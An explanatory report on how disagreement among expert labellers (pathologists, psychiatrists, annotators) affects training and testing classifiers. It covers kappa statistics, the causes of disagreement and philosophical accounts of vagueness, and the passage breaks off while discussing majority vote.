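# Subjective labels and expert disagreement: when automating a classification decision is unwise

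## Labels, experts and how agreement is measured

A classifier sorts cases into categories, such as biopsies into benign or malignant, social media posts into permitted or forbidden, and card payments into normal or fraudulent. The category a case receives is its label. To build most modern classifiers, developers collect many labelled cases, and a training program adjusts the classifier until its output matches the labels as closely as possible. For many tasks, the labels come from human experts, such as pathologists, psychiatrists or lawyers. On many of these tasks, two qualified experts may label the same case differently. This disagreement matters most where an organisation is considering full automation, in which the classifier's label takes effect without a person deciding the case.

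### Learning from labelled cases

In *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, Gitau (2026) describes the usual way to train and test a classifier for medical images. Developers collect the images, experts label each one, and the developers set some aside as a test set. They train the classifier on the rest. The classifier produces a label for an image, and the training program measures how far that output is from the expert's label and slightly adjusts the classifier's internal numbers to reduce the difference. The program repeats this many times. The developers then run the classifier on the test set, and its accuracy is the fraction of test images on which its label matches the expert's. The experts' labels therefore serve as both the training target and the standard for measuring accuracy.

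Pathologists diagnose breast biopsies by examining thin, stained slices of tissue under a microscope. The possible findings range from benign tissue, through atypia (abnormal-looking cells that are not cancer) and ductal carcinoma in situ, or DCIS (abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts), to invasive cancer. *Assessment of Machine Learning of Breast Pathology Structures for Automated Differentiation* (Mercan, Mehta and colleagues, 2019) describes an early classifier for this whole range, built from digital scans of 240 biopsies. Three experienced pathologists first read every scan separately, then met to agree on a diagnosis and mark the regions that supported it, 428 in all. The classifier first decided whether a biopsy was invasive, then whether it was benign, and then whether it was DCIS or atypia. Its accuracy in telling DCIS from atypia was 0.85, against 0.80 for practising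 pathologists who had read the same biopsies, but the pathologists did better on the first two decisions. In all three comparisons, an answer counted as correct if it matched the diagnosis the panel of three had agreed on.

### Ground truth and the people who supply it

Ground truth is the usual name for the labels that developers treat as correct when they train or test a classifier, wherever the labels came from. The term has been used in remote sensing since the 1960s, where it can mean a measurement made at ground level rather than an interpretation of an image taken from far above. In machine learning, the ground truth is often itself an interpretation. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, argue that every ground truth results from choices about who labels the data, which categories are available and what happens to doubtful cases. One of their examples is a widely used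 mushroom dataset labelled from a field guide. Its compilers classed mushrooms of unknown edibility as poisonous, which is a sensible precaution for foragers. But the dataset no longer records which mushrooms those were, and researchers have since treated "edible" and "poisonous" as plain facts.

Sometimes no expert has looked at a case in order to label it. Two large public collections of chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, carry labels that a program generated from radiologists' written reports. For *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two board-certified radiologists each reviewed 120 images from each collection, and each agreed with the official labels less than 60% of the time. They also disagreed with each other, usually with one confirming the disease named in the label while the other saw nothing wrong or could not make out the disease.

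For some tasks, the correct label eventually becomes known without experts, as when a bank learns whether a borrower repaid. But no instrument can measure "atypia" on a slide, because tissue varies continuously and the profession chose where to divide it into categories. In Gitau's own field, a diagnosis of multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, requires among other things that at least 10% of the marrow cells are plasma cells of a certain kind. The diagnosis therefore depends on a count that includes borderline cells, which experienced haematologists classify differently. Gitau thinks that neither of two such haematologists is simply wrong, because they are applying slightly different versions of a standard that nobody has ever fully written down. A label like this, which depends partly on the judgement or values of the person who gives it, is a subjective label. Högberg and colleagues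 point out that a single expert can also be inconsistent, since the same radiologist may read the same image differently on a second occasion.

### Percent agreement and kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases to which two people give the same label. Suppose two pathologists, A and B, each read the same 100 slides and call every slide either atypia or benign, with these results:

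| | B: atypia | B: benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: atypia** | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| **A: benign** | 15 | 40 | 55 |
| **Total** | 45 | 55 | 100 |

They agree on 30 + 40 = 70 slides, so the observed agreement is 0.70, or 70%.

That sounds respectable until one asks how well they would have done without looking. If each pathologist had dealt out labels at random, keeping only the habit of saying "atypia" 45% of the time, both would have said atypia on 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025 of the slides and both would have said benign on 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025. Chance alone would therefore have produced agreement of 0.505. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, takes this into account:

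kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.70 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) = 0.195 / 0.495, or about 0.39. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, suggest reading kappa in terms of disagreement, which many people will find easier. The two pathologists disagreed on 30% of the slides, whereas random labelling would have made them disagree on 49.5%. They therefore disagreed about 61% as often as expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 1 − 0.61 = 0.39.

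Kappa does not show which rater is right. It is 0.39 whether A is right on all 30 disputed slides, B is right on all of them, or each is right on half. Two pathologists who trained under the same mistaken teacher could reach a kappa of 1 and both be wrong. Kappa also does not show why raters differ. Carelessness, different ideas of where atypia begins, and truly borderline slides can all produce the same table of counts.

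Kappa also depends on how common each label is, which misleads even people who use it regularly. If the 30 disputed slides stay the same but atypia is rare, so that both pathologists see it on only 5 slides and both say benign on 65, they still agree on 70 slides out of 100. But chance agreement rises to 0.68, and kappa falls to 0.06. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) shows the same effect with real data from two veterinary eye specialists who judged whether each of 60 dogs was fit for breeding. For the left eyes, the two agreed in 53 of 60 cases (88%), but kappa was only 0.18 because nearly every eye passed. When the researchers rearranged the counts so that passes and failures were about equally common, still with 53 agreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

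The kappa of 0.18 reflects real disagreement. Between them, the two specialists failed eight of those left eyes, but they both failed only one. If the purpose of the examination is to catch the bad eyes, that is poor agreement, and the 88% hides it. The problem lies less in the formula than in comparing kappas from groups of cases with different mixes of labels, or in publishing a kappa without the table of counts behind it.

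Cohen's kappa also depends on the direction of the disagreements. Suppose that on all 30 disputed slides in the worked example, A said atypia and B said benign. A would then be calling atypia twice as often as B, on 60 slides against 30. Cohen's kappa would rise slightly, to 0.44, because raters who use the labels at such different rates would agree less often by chance. A variant called the intraclass kappa calculates chance agreement from the average of the two raters' rates, and it would stay at 0.39. The two versions are equal whenever A and B use each label as often as each other.

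Researchers often describe kappa values in words, but they use several competing scales. A kappa of 0.28 is "fair" on one widely used scale, "poor" on another and "questionable" on a third. Kowalska and colleagues call the cut-off points somewhat arbitrary, so it is safer to quote the number itself.

### How far apart experts can be

The best-known measurement of disagreement among pathologists comes from Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*. The study was completed by 115 pathologists from eight US states who read breast biopsies in their ordinary work. Each read 60 slides from a pool of 240, one slide per case, for a total of 6,900 readings. They knew the woman's age and the type of biopsy, and had no time limit. For comparison, three internationally recognised breast pathologists read all 240 slides separately,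 then settled their differences in discussion over four full-day meetings.

The 115 pathologists gave the same diagnosis as this panel in 75.3% of their readings. The average conceals a great deal, as the breakdown by diagnosis shows:

| Panel's final diagnosis | Readings | Same as panel | Less severe | More severe | Panel members' own first readings: same as final diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
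| Benign without atypia | 2,070 | 87% | – | 13% | 91% |
| Atypia | 2,070 | 48% | 35% | 17% | 80% |
| DCIS | 2,097 | 84% | 13% | 3% | 97% |
| Invasive cancer | 663 | 96% | 4% | – | 97% |

Pathologists disagree very little about invasive cancer. They were slightly more likely to disagree with the panel about atypia than to agree with it, and their diagnoses were sometimes more severe than the panel's and sometimes less. When 27 pathologists read one atypia slide, 9 called it benign, 13 called it atypia and 5 called it DCIS. A woman may have surgery or radiation that she does not need if a pathologist reads her atypia as DCIS, while a benign reading may mean she misses the closer monitoring that doctors might otherwise offer her.

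Before discussion, the panel's three members were unanimous on 180 of the 240 slides (75%). This is close to the 75.3% above, but the two figures aren't comparable, because unanimity among three people is a harder test than a match between one reading and a fixed answer. The members' individual first readings matched the final consensus 90.3% of the time, but that figure is somewhat inflated because they wrote the consensus themselves. Agreement between pairs of members is a fairer measure. It averaged at most about 83%, since all three agreed on three-quarters of the slides and no more than two agreed on the rest.

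Elmore and colleagues found that the disagreement was spread widely across both pathologists and slides, so it apparently did not come from a few weak readers. Experience helped modestly. Pathologists who read 20 or more breast cases a week matched the panel 80% of the time, compared with 72% for those who read fewer than five. The pathologists also had some sense of which readings were less reliable, matching the panel in 63% of readings where they said they would have wanted a second opinion and 82% where they did not.

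The 75.3% figure may not carry over to hospital practice. Elmore and colleagues deliberately included many difficult slides, so atypia made up 30% of the cases, compared with perhaps 4% to 10% of real biopsies. Participants also saw only one slide per case, whereas a pathologist at work would usually have several and could order further stains or ask a colleague. *Some Diagnostic Variability in Interpreting Breast Biopsy Slides*, in The ASCO Post, gives estimates for the ordinary mix of biopsies. The panel would confirm 92.3% of all diagnoses made from a single slide, but it would put 53.6% of atypia diagnoses in a less severe category. For a patient diagnosed with atypia, the second figure is the relevant one. It is so high because benign biopsies far outnumber atypia in practice, so even a modest rate of misreading them as atypia produces a large share of all atypia diagnoses.

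The panel is a carefully chosen point of comparison, but nobody has shown that its classifications are correct. Elmore and colleagues state that they have no evidence that the panel's classifications predict patient outcomes any better than those of the 115 pathologists.

Agreement can be even lower in psychiatry, where clinicians have no slide to examine under a microscope. Before publishing the fifth edition of its diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association tested how reliably clinicians could apply it. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) reports the results from eleven academic centres. Two clinicians interviewed the same patient on separate occasions, in their usual way and without knowing of any earlier diagnosis, and then completed a computerised symptom checklist. The paper reports their agreement as an intraclass kappa.

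For major depressive disorder in adults, one of the most common diagnoses in psychiatry, kappa was 0.28 (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.35). It ranged from 0.13 to 0.42 across the four sites that tested it. At the Houston site, kappa was 0.25 and clinicians diagnosed depression in about 36% of patients, which works out to agreement on roughly 65% of patients, compared with 54% expected by chance. When one clinician there diagnosed a patient with depression, the other had only about an even chance of doing the same.

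Under the same conditions, kappa was much higher for other diagnoses, at 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder and 0.78 for major neurocognitive disorder, the manual's term for dementia and similar conditions. The interviews or the clinicians in general are therefore unlikely to explain the low figure for depression. An editorial on the trials, *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, attributes much of the low agreement to the diagnosis itself, whose criteria cover everyone from gravely disabled patients to people who never seek treatment. It also notes that a single interview provides limited evidence for a diagnosis, and that the trials did not test whether clinicians become more reliable when they follow a patient over time. Unlike two pathologists examining the same slide, the two clinicians also had slightly different information, because a patient may say something in a second interview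 that did not come up in the first.

The gap in kappa between the two fields may well be real, but its size means little because the two figures come from different kinds of comparison. Applying Cohen's formula to Elmore and colleagues' full table of readings gives about 0.66 between the pathologists and the panel. That figure compares single readers with a settled consensus, over four categories and a hand-picked mix of cases, while the 0.28 compares two individuals on a yes-or-no question.

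A hospital that wanted software to tell atypia from benign tissue, or a clinic that wanted it to diagnose depression, would probably have to train and test the software on labels like these. The disagreement between experts could be a reason to leave the decision with a person, or a reason to automate it, since a patient's diagnosis should not depend on which doctor is on duty.

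## Why experts give different labels

Whether a disagreement counts for or against automation depends partly on what caused it. *Understanding diagnostic variability in breast pathology* (Allison, Reisch and colleagues, 2014) analysed transcripts of 16 hours of meetings, covering 201 biopsies, held by the panel of three pathologists in the breast biopsy study. Some disagreements came from a poor slide or too little tissue, and others from a diagnosis filed under the wrong heading. Where the cause lay with the pathologists themselves, they mostly differed in professional opinion about whether the slide met the criteria, most often the criteria for atypia.

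This report separates five causes of disagreement because they call for different remedies: slips and inconsistency within one person, missing information, a category with no sharp boundary, different thresholds for the same evidence, and different values. Causes can also be sorted in other ways. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 120 works on labelled language data, Xu and Jurgens (2026) sort them by whether they lie in the data, the task or the annotator (the person who gives the label). A dispute often has more than one cause.

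### Slips and inconsistency within one person

Sometimes labels differ simply because someone misfiled a diagnosis. Looking again is enough to correct the mistake, and the breast biopsy researchers designed a standard electronic form to prevent it.

Knowing what to do is harder when someone looks at the same case twice and honestly changes their mind. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study in which pathologists who reread atypia slides gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time. Xu and Jurgens cite another in which annotators contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

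*E-Waste-Bench* (2026) reports both kinds of inconsistency among annotators who sorted photographs of data-centre hardware into 24 classes. Two annotators chose different classes for 26% of images, and an annotator who saw an image again about 200 tasks later changed their earlier choice 16% of the time. This suggests that more than half of the disagreement between two annotators would remain even if they had identical habits. The estimate is rough because many disputed images were deliberately included in the test set.

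Having the same expert label a case several times removes careless mistakes. It also makes the majority label more consistent when the expert leans one way, because someone who sees atypia in seven readings out of ten will usually produce a majority for atypia. If the expert is split five to five, further readings only confirm the split.

### Missing information

In *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions* (El Sheikh, Mansour and colleagues, 2024), thirteen British and Irish breast pathology experts assessed ten slides that a local group had already failed to agree on. On one of them, eight experts saw atypia and five did not. The researchers then applied stains that pick out particular types of cell. These revealed a uniform abnormal population, and the experts agreed on atypia. They had disagreed because the standard slide did not contain enough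 information to settle the question, not because anyone had been careless.

Sometimes the missing information exists but is hard to get. Atypical ductal hyperplasia, a common form of atypia, looks the same under the microscope as the mildest grade of DCIS, and pathologists tell them apart by size, usually with a limit of 2 mm. A needle biopsy may take only the edge of a larger lesion, so the *Second International Consensus Conference on lesions of uncertain malignant potential* warns that a needle sample alone cannot definitely separate the two. Two pathologists who disagree about such a sample may be guessing differently about tissue neither has seen. Examining more tissue would settle the question, but it would have to be cut out of the patient.

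### Categories with no sharp boundary

The 2 mm limit also shows how a profession can set a boundary where there is no natural one. The review *Atypical ductal hyperplasia* calls the limit arbitrary and explains that pathologists added it because they could not reliably tell the two conditions apart by appearance. *Atypical Ductal Hyperplasia at the Margin of Lumpectomy* describes the distinction as one of quantity rather than biology, and notes that there is still no general agreement on the criteria. An arbitrary limit can remove disagreement if everyone adopts it and can measure the lesion, but it gives different names to lesions of 1.9 mm and 2.1 mm, which are practically the same.

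Another remedy is a rule for doubtful cases. According to *Preneoplastic Low-Risk Mammary Ductal Lesions*, the World Health Organization recommends classifying a lesion that falls between atypia and DCIS as severe atypia and removing it by local excision. Oddly, a patient whose doctors called the same lesion low-risk DCIS could qualify for a trial of monitoring and so avoid the operation.

Pathologists have no agreed measurement for the other boundary of atypia, where it shades into benign tissue. El Sheikh and colleagues' ten slides all showed columnar cell lesions, in which the cells lining the breast's small ducts become tall and often crowded. In the UK, a woman with this finding alone goes back to routine screening. If the pathologist also sees a mild form of atypia called flat epithelial atypia, she has another biopsy. If that finds no cancer, she then has a mammogram every year for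 five years.

The experts first read the slides alone, then discussed them in two online meetings and voted again. Overall agreement rose from 64% to 77%. Four of the ten cases show how differently discussion could turn out:

| Case | Reading alone: atypia / no atypia | After two meetings: atypia / no atypia |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 / 13 | 0 / 11 |
| 5 | 9 / 4 | 11 / 0 |
| 7 | 10 / 3 | 3 / 6 |
| 10 | 7 / 6 | 5 / 4 |

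Not everyone voted the second time, so the rows are not exact before-and-after comparisons. But case 7 went from a large majority for atypia to a majority against it, so taking the first vote as ground truth would have meant recording the opposite label. Case 10 stayed almost evenly split after long discussion. The experts also disagreed about what the evidence meant. When cells no longer lined up in the same direction, some took this as a sign of atypia and others as a sign against it.

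El Sheikh and colleagues suggest clearer criteria, including a size limit "even if arbitrary", or a new category for lesions that look abnormal but don't fit the existing definition. Either might raise agreement, though it is less clear that more discussion would. Allison and colleagues' panel reached a consensus on every case, but it had three members and had to produce reference diagnoses. Thirteen experts who were not required to agree continued to disagree.

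### Different thresholds for the same evidence

Two experts can see the same evidence and still differ about how much of it justifies a label. In *Deep learning for detecting pulmonary tuberculosis via chest radiography* (Kazemzadeh, Yu and colleagues, 2021), radiologists in India and the United States read the same 1,262 chest X-rays. Laboratory tests had confirmed tuberculosis in 217 of the patients. The median American radiologist flagged more of the patients who had the disease than the median Indian radiologist did (84% against 74%), but correctly cleared fewer of those who didn't have it (71% against 86%).

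Reading this set of X-rays as the Americans did would catch roughly 22 more cases of tuberculosis and raise roughly 157 more false alarms. Both groups' results lay close to the same curve of trade-offs between detected cases and false alarms, so neither group was plainly better, but they differed in how readily they called a film positive. Agreeing on a threshold would remove most of a disagreement like this, and the people who set it would have to decide how many false alarms to accept for each extra case detected.

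Experts find it harder to agree on a threshold when the evidence has no units. Premature babies can develop plus disease, an abnormal widening and twisting of the blood vessels in the retina, which helps doctors decide when to treat. Campbell, Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues (2016), in *Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity*, asked eight experts to class images as normal, pre-plus or plus. When the researchers put the images in order of severity, they found that each expert applied a personal cut-off fairly consistently. A companion paper with the same main title, by Kalpathy-Cramer, Campbell and colleagues (2016), compared two ways of asking. Six experts who classified 34 images had an average kappa of only 0.27, on a version that gives partial credit for near misses. When they looked at pairs of images and said which was worse, their rankings correlated at 0.84 on average, where 1 would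 be perfect.

That comparison helps tell the causes apart. If experts rank cases in the same order but label them differently, they are using different thresholds. The experts who disagreed about whether the same cell pattern was evidence for or against atypia probably would not have ranked their slides in the same order, so a shared threshold would not have been enough to resolve their disagreement. For plus disease, both papers recommend a continuous severity score, but doctors would still have to choose the score at which to treat.

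### Different values

People who have all the context and agree on what a comment says may still disagree about whether it is hateful. Xu and Jurgens report that annotators' political and racial attitudes correlate with what they label toxic, including how they label African American English, and that moral values influence judgements of offensiveness more than geography or culture does. They also warn against inferring a person's opinions from their demographic group. On less socially charged tasks, such as judging whether two words have similar meanings, demographic traits do not consistently explain the disagreements.

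A difference in values can be difficult to tell from a difference in knowledge. In one study that Xu and Jurgens cite, members of a community labelled gang-related language differently from academic annotators. The community members may have cared about different things, or they may just have known what the words meant. Explaining the slang to the academics would remove the disagreement only in the second case.

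Many cases are easy to label. In *AnimalFarm* (2026), a study of hateful images featuring human-like animal characters, two annotators agreed on whether an image was hateful 96% of the time. They rarely disagreed about images with explicit props such as a noose. But most images had the same label, so the annotators would often have agreed by chance, and agreement corrected for chance was only 0.56. A third annotator settled the disputes. Among the images that AI systems had generated from text alone, the first two disagreed on 141, and the third labeled 74 of these hateful and 67 not hateful. That split is close to what coin flips would have produced, but the finished dataset records these labels in the same way as the unanimous ones.

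A written policy can make annotators consistent even when their values differ, because they can apply a rule they dislike. They then disagree about which rule to use. Unlike the radiologists, who might readily accept a common threshold, people with different values have reasons to object to whichever rule is chosen.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise* (2021), classify disagreement by its pattern in the data. They define noise as unwanted variation between judgements that should be the same, and see it as a reason to rely more on rules and algorithms. They exclude matters of taste, since nobody minds when people differ about those.

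Level noise is the difference between people's averages. One judge is harsher than another across all cases. Pattern noise is what remains when a judge is harsher than usual on some cases and more lenient on others, compared with colleagues. Part of it is stable, such as a judge who is always hard on fraud. The rest is occasion noise, which comes from passing influences such as mood or fatigue, and would make the same judge decide the same case differently next week. Measured as standard deviations, they combine like this:

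system noise² = level noise² + stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

In the book's main example, 208 American federal judges sentenced the same 16 hypothetical offenders. The average sentence was 7.0 years and the system noise was 3.4 years. Level noise and pattern noise (both parts together) were each 2.4 years. Their squares add up to the square of the system noise, as 2.4² + 2.4² is about 3.4².

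When one person labels inconsistently, the result is occasion noise. A personal threshold mostly produces level noise. Unclear boundaries and different values tend to produce stable pattern noise, because people weigh particular features differently. These links are only approximate, and the statistics alone are not enough to identify the cause. A stable pattern could come from a mistaken belief, a defensible reading of a vague criterion or a moral conviction.

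### Physician disagreement in HealthBench

Borgohain and Mariathas tried a similar division on a much larger set of expert labels from HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of how well AI systems answer health questions. To check the test's grading, physicians read AI answers and judged whether each one met a written criterion. The data contain 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one answer paired with one criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. They said "met" 77% of the time, and two physicians answering at random at that rate would disagree on about 35% of cases, so kappa is a little under 0.4.

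Borgohain and Mariathas then examined what explained the variance in the labels, which were either "met" or "not met". The physician's identity explained 2.4% of the variance, so there was little level noise. Leaving out the votes of the seven most unusual physicians changed the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The criterion being applied explained 15.8% of the variance. The remaining 81.8% was unexplained, and medical specialty and the other information attached to the cases barely reduced it.

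The unexplained 81.8% of the variation includes real differences between cases as well as disagreement, although Borgohain and Mariathas describe it as pattern noise plus occasion noise. Their statistical model has no term for the case itself, so the ordinary difference between AI answers that meet a criterion and those that plainly fail it also ends up in the unexplained part. Their figures give a rough estimate of each share. For yes-or-no labels, the variance within a pair of physicians is half the rate at which they disagree, so a disagreement rate of 22% gives a variance of 0.11, or about 61% of the total variance of 0.18. Subtracting the 2.4% due to individual physicians leaves about 58%. Roughly 58 of the 81.8 points are therefore case-by-case disagreement, and the other 23 or so are real differences between cases.

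A separate group of physicians had tagged some questions as lacking context or ambiguously phrased, and others as medically uncertain in a way that no further information would fix. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases in the first group, which also included any question with both problems, compared with 13.4% of those with only medical uncertainty and 13.2% of those with neither. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing therefore raised the odds of disagreement by a factor of 2.55, while medical uncertainty alone had no clear effect (odds ratio 1.01, 95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25).

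This is decent evidence that missing information causes disagreement and that better-written questions would reduce it. But the tags explained only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Vagueness was also not randomly assigned, so vague questions may differ from the rest in other ways.

These physicians were grading text, not diagnosing patients, so the result doesn't show that doctors agree about uncertain medicine either. Two doctors who would treat a patient differently can easily agree that an answer admits the uncertainty, if that is the criterion. No physician graded the same case twice, so it is unknown how much of the disagreement was occasion noise. More graders per case would average out occasion noise, but they would mainly measure stable disagreement more precisely.

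### Asking for a fact or for a judgement

The wording of the question can also change the labels. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) made up four simple codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a building's rules for dogs and a forum's rules for comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as a large dog or a meal high in sugar. The researchers collected 2,000 images or comments for each code, and online workers labelled every one under two conditions, with 20 workers in each.

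In the first condition, workers said whether each feature was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted a violation if a worker ticked any of the three. In the second, workers read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then picked the features that justified their answer. Workers who described features produced more violations, although the two methods should logically give the same result. The difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. For meals, the two conditions gave significantly different labels for 38% of all items and 63% of the items that people already disagreed about.

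The researchers tested whether context explained the difference, since "high skin exposure" means different things at a party and in an office. In a third condition, workers described features knowing what the descriptions were for, but the results still differed from the direct judgements. Reversing the order of the questions, so that workers assessed features before judging the violation, made no significant difference.

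Balagopalan and colleagues think people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation, because a wrong accusation can harm someone, while a wrong description is only inaccurate. If so, the purpose of the label shifts the threshold people apply. Scientific American's *Algorithms Are Making Important Decisions. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* gives an example close to hate speech, in which annotators were more likely to say that a comment contained negative remarks about race, religion or similar traits than to say that it broke a rule against such remarks.

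Classifiers trained on the descriptive labels were harsher too. When tested against people's direct judgements, they lost about as much accuracy as a classifier loses when 20% to 40% of its training labels are corrupted. A company that buys cheap descriptive labels and applies the rule afterwards could therefore build a stricter system than anyone intended.

The workers were not experts, and their answers had no real consequences. A judge or an experienced moderator might separate facts from verdicts more cleanly, or might hesitate even more before giving a verdict that has consequences. The experiment doesn't show which would happen. It also doesn't show which set of labels is correct, although a system meant to reproduce people's verdicts should presumably be trained on verdicts.

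### What coarser categories gain and lose

Asking for less detail can reduce disagreement. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision*, Bible, Qi and Toyoura (2026) studied webcam images of Mount Fuji that people had labelled as perfect, clear, cloudy or obscured, depending on how well they could see the mountain. Labels from 22 people, nearly all of them students, matched those of a reference annotator only 49.1% of the time. When the researchers merged the first two classes into "good" and the last two into "poor", agreement rose to 90.2%.

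Merging the labels worked because it removed the boundaries that annotators disagreed about. When the reference annotator had chosen "cloudy", the others chose "obscured" 59% of the time and "cloudy" only 21%. The reference annotator was also inconsistent, changing 54% of the exact labels on 232 images after about three months. Some of those changes may have involved a separate class for unusable images, since only 161 of the 232 received a visibility label both times. Of those 161, 89% stayed within the same category, good or poor.

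Merging categories can never lower the percentage of agreement, because labels that matched before still match afterwards. It also raises the agreement expected by chance. A higher percentage is therefore not enough to show that the coarser labels are better, and merging always loses information. In this case, "cloudy" meant that the mountain was still visible and "obscured" meant that it was mostly or entirely hidden. A traveller deciding whether to make the trip might care about that difference.

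Högberg and colleagues describe the same trade-off in a classifier of Martian terrain. It reached 74% accuracy with 14 terrain types, and a new version reached 92% after its developers regrouped the same pixels into 5 types. These figures measure how often a model matches its labels rather than how often people agree with each other, but the choice is similar. Högberg and colleagues say that the right set of classes depends on the use. Mission planners choosing a landing site for a rover have to decide which distinctions matter and how much accuracy they need.

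Pathologists can label two conditions of the breast's lobules, atypical lobular hyperplasia and lobular carcinoma in situ, separately or as a single category. *Inter-observer reproducibility of classical lobular neoplasia (B3 lesions) in preoperative breast biopsies* cites earlier research in which pathologists diagnosed them correctly 17% and 58% of the time as separate conditions, but 74% of the time as a single category. Merging them loses little if doctors would manage both the same way. Merging atypia with DCIS would also raise agreement, but it would group women who may need only closer monitoring with women who may need surgery.

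Collecting finer labels is sometimes better. Bible and colleagues suggest asking people for a visibility score from 0 to 100 and deriving the classes later. This keeps the detail and postpones choosing the class boundaries until someone knows what the labels are for.

### Whether a disputed case has a correct label

Philosophers have long argued about whether a case must have a correct label when experts have all the information, make no mistakes and still disagree. Their answers for a borderline biopsy differ from their answers for a comment that may or may not be hateful.

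The biopsy looks like a problem of vagueness. A row of slides could run from clear atypia to plainly benign tissue, with each slide differing from the last by too little to see. If such a small change can never turn atypia into benign tissue, the last slide must also be atypia, which is absurd. In *Vagueness* (1994), the philosopher Timothy Williamson accepts the surprising conclusion that one slide in the row really is the last case of atypia. The way people use the word fixes the boundary, but the relationship is too complicated for anyone to work out where the boundary lies. If pathologists had used "atypia" slightly differently, the boundary would have been elsewhere without their noticing. Someone who correctly labels a slide near the boundary is therefore right by luck and does not know the answer.

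Williamson's main argument is that the alternatives violate basic logic. Suppose "this slide is atypia" is neither true nor false. The sentence is true if the slide is atypia, so the slide is not atypia. The sentence is false if the slide is not atypia, so the slide is also not not atypia, which contradicts the first conclusion.

Rival theories are meant to avoid this. In Kit Fine's *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975), a statement is true if it holds on every acceptable way of making its words precise, false if it holds on none, and otherwise neither. This fits the feeling that a borderline slide has no correct label. But it also implies that some slide in the row is the last case of atypia, even though there is no particular slide of which this is true, which many people find hard to accept. In degree theories, "this slide is atypia" might be 0.6 true. On the usual version, "this slide is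 atypia and is not atypia" can then be up to half true, when it ought to be plainly false.

The choice between these theories matters less to a hospital than it first appears, because on both views the developers of a classifier cannot obtain correct labels for these slides. If Williamson is right, one of two disagreeing pathologists is wrong, but neither a better microscope nor a larger panel could show which. If Fine is right, neither has the correct label. A degree theory that takes the proportion of experts who say "atypia" as the degree of truth does not solve the problem, because a 60% vote could just as well come from different thresholds or missing information.

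A simpler possibility is that experts are following different versions of an unwritten standard, as Gitau suggests. They may then mean slightly different things by the same word, and each could be right in their own sense. The profession could then make one label correct by writing the standard down, just as the 2 mm limit decides between atypia and DCIS when a pathologist can see the whole lesion.

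Vagueness explains less of the disagreement about hateful speech. Some comments are borderline for everyone, but people also confidently give opposite labels to the same comment.

In *Faultless Disagreement* (2004), the philosopher Max Kölbel describes a situation in which one person believes something, another believes the opposite, and neither has made a mistake. Matters of taste are the natural example. Kölbel argues that some claims are true only relative to a person's perspective, and that the mistake is to believe something untrue from one's own perspective. This is his reply to the argument that one of the two people must be wrong. If a comment is hateful, for example, the person who denies it is mistaken, and if it is not, the other person is. That argument still holds for objective matters, because perspectives on them cannot differ in this way.

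Kölbel's theory fits the biopsy poorly. El Sheikh's experts gave reasons, changed their minds, and agreed once the extra stains showed what the cells were. People don't settle whether a food tastes good that way. The theory does fit part of the dispute about hateful speech, especially how offensive a remark feels. But many people think that someone who sees nothing hateful in a racial slur is wrong, not just looking from a different perspective. The theory allows for that, since whether a remark is hateful might be an objective matter. That is still in dispute, so the theory explains how both sides could be faultless but doesn't show that they are.

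The philosopher W. B. Gallie offers a third account in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956). People use concepts such as art, democracy and social justice to credit something with a valued achievement. The achievement has several parts, which people rank differently, and its meaning can change with circumstances. Each side knows that others dispute its use of the concept, and defends that use against theirs. He adds that all sides trace the concept back to an example whose authority they accept, and that their competition may help develop what was good in it. Gallie thinks these disputes are genuine and that both sides have respectable reasons, but that argument cannot finally settle them.

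"Atypia" does not meet these conditions. It is a technical term that nobody uses as praise, and pathologists could replace it with a better predictor of cancer. "Hateful" meets only some of them, because it condemns rather than praises and has no agreed original example. But it has several parts that people rank differently, such as the speaker's intention, the words, the target and the likely harm. People also know that others use the word differently, and they argue about it with reasons. If Gallie's account is loosened to include terms of condemnation, it probably describes this dispute better than vagueness or taste does.

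Gallie also argued that someone who recognises that a concept is essentially contested can go on defending their own use of it, but should treat rival uses as a lasting source of criticism. This is a reason for a platform that labels comments to record which annotators were outvoted.

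## Turning disputed labels into training data

Suppose five pathologists read the same breast biopsy slide, and three label it atypia while two label it benign. A training program usually compares the classifier's output with one target for each slide, so the developers have to turn the five opinions into one target. Depending on the method they choose, that target can be "atypia", "benign" or a number in between.

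### Majority vote and adjudication

The simplest method is majority vote. Suppose five pathologists disagree about a slide, but most call it atypia. The developers record atypia as the label and train the classifier on it. This works well if the slide has a correct label, the pathologists are about equally reliable and they make their mistakes independently. If each of them is right 70% of the time, a majority of five is right about 84% of the time. But majority vote discards the disagreement. In the dataset, this slide looks exactly like one that all five called atypia, so training pushes the classifier to be equally sure of both.

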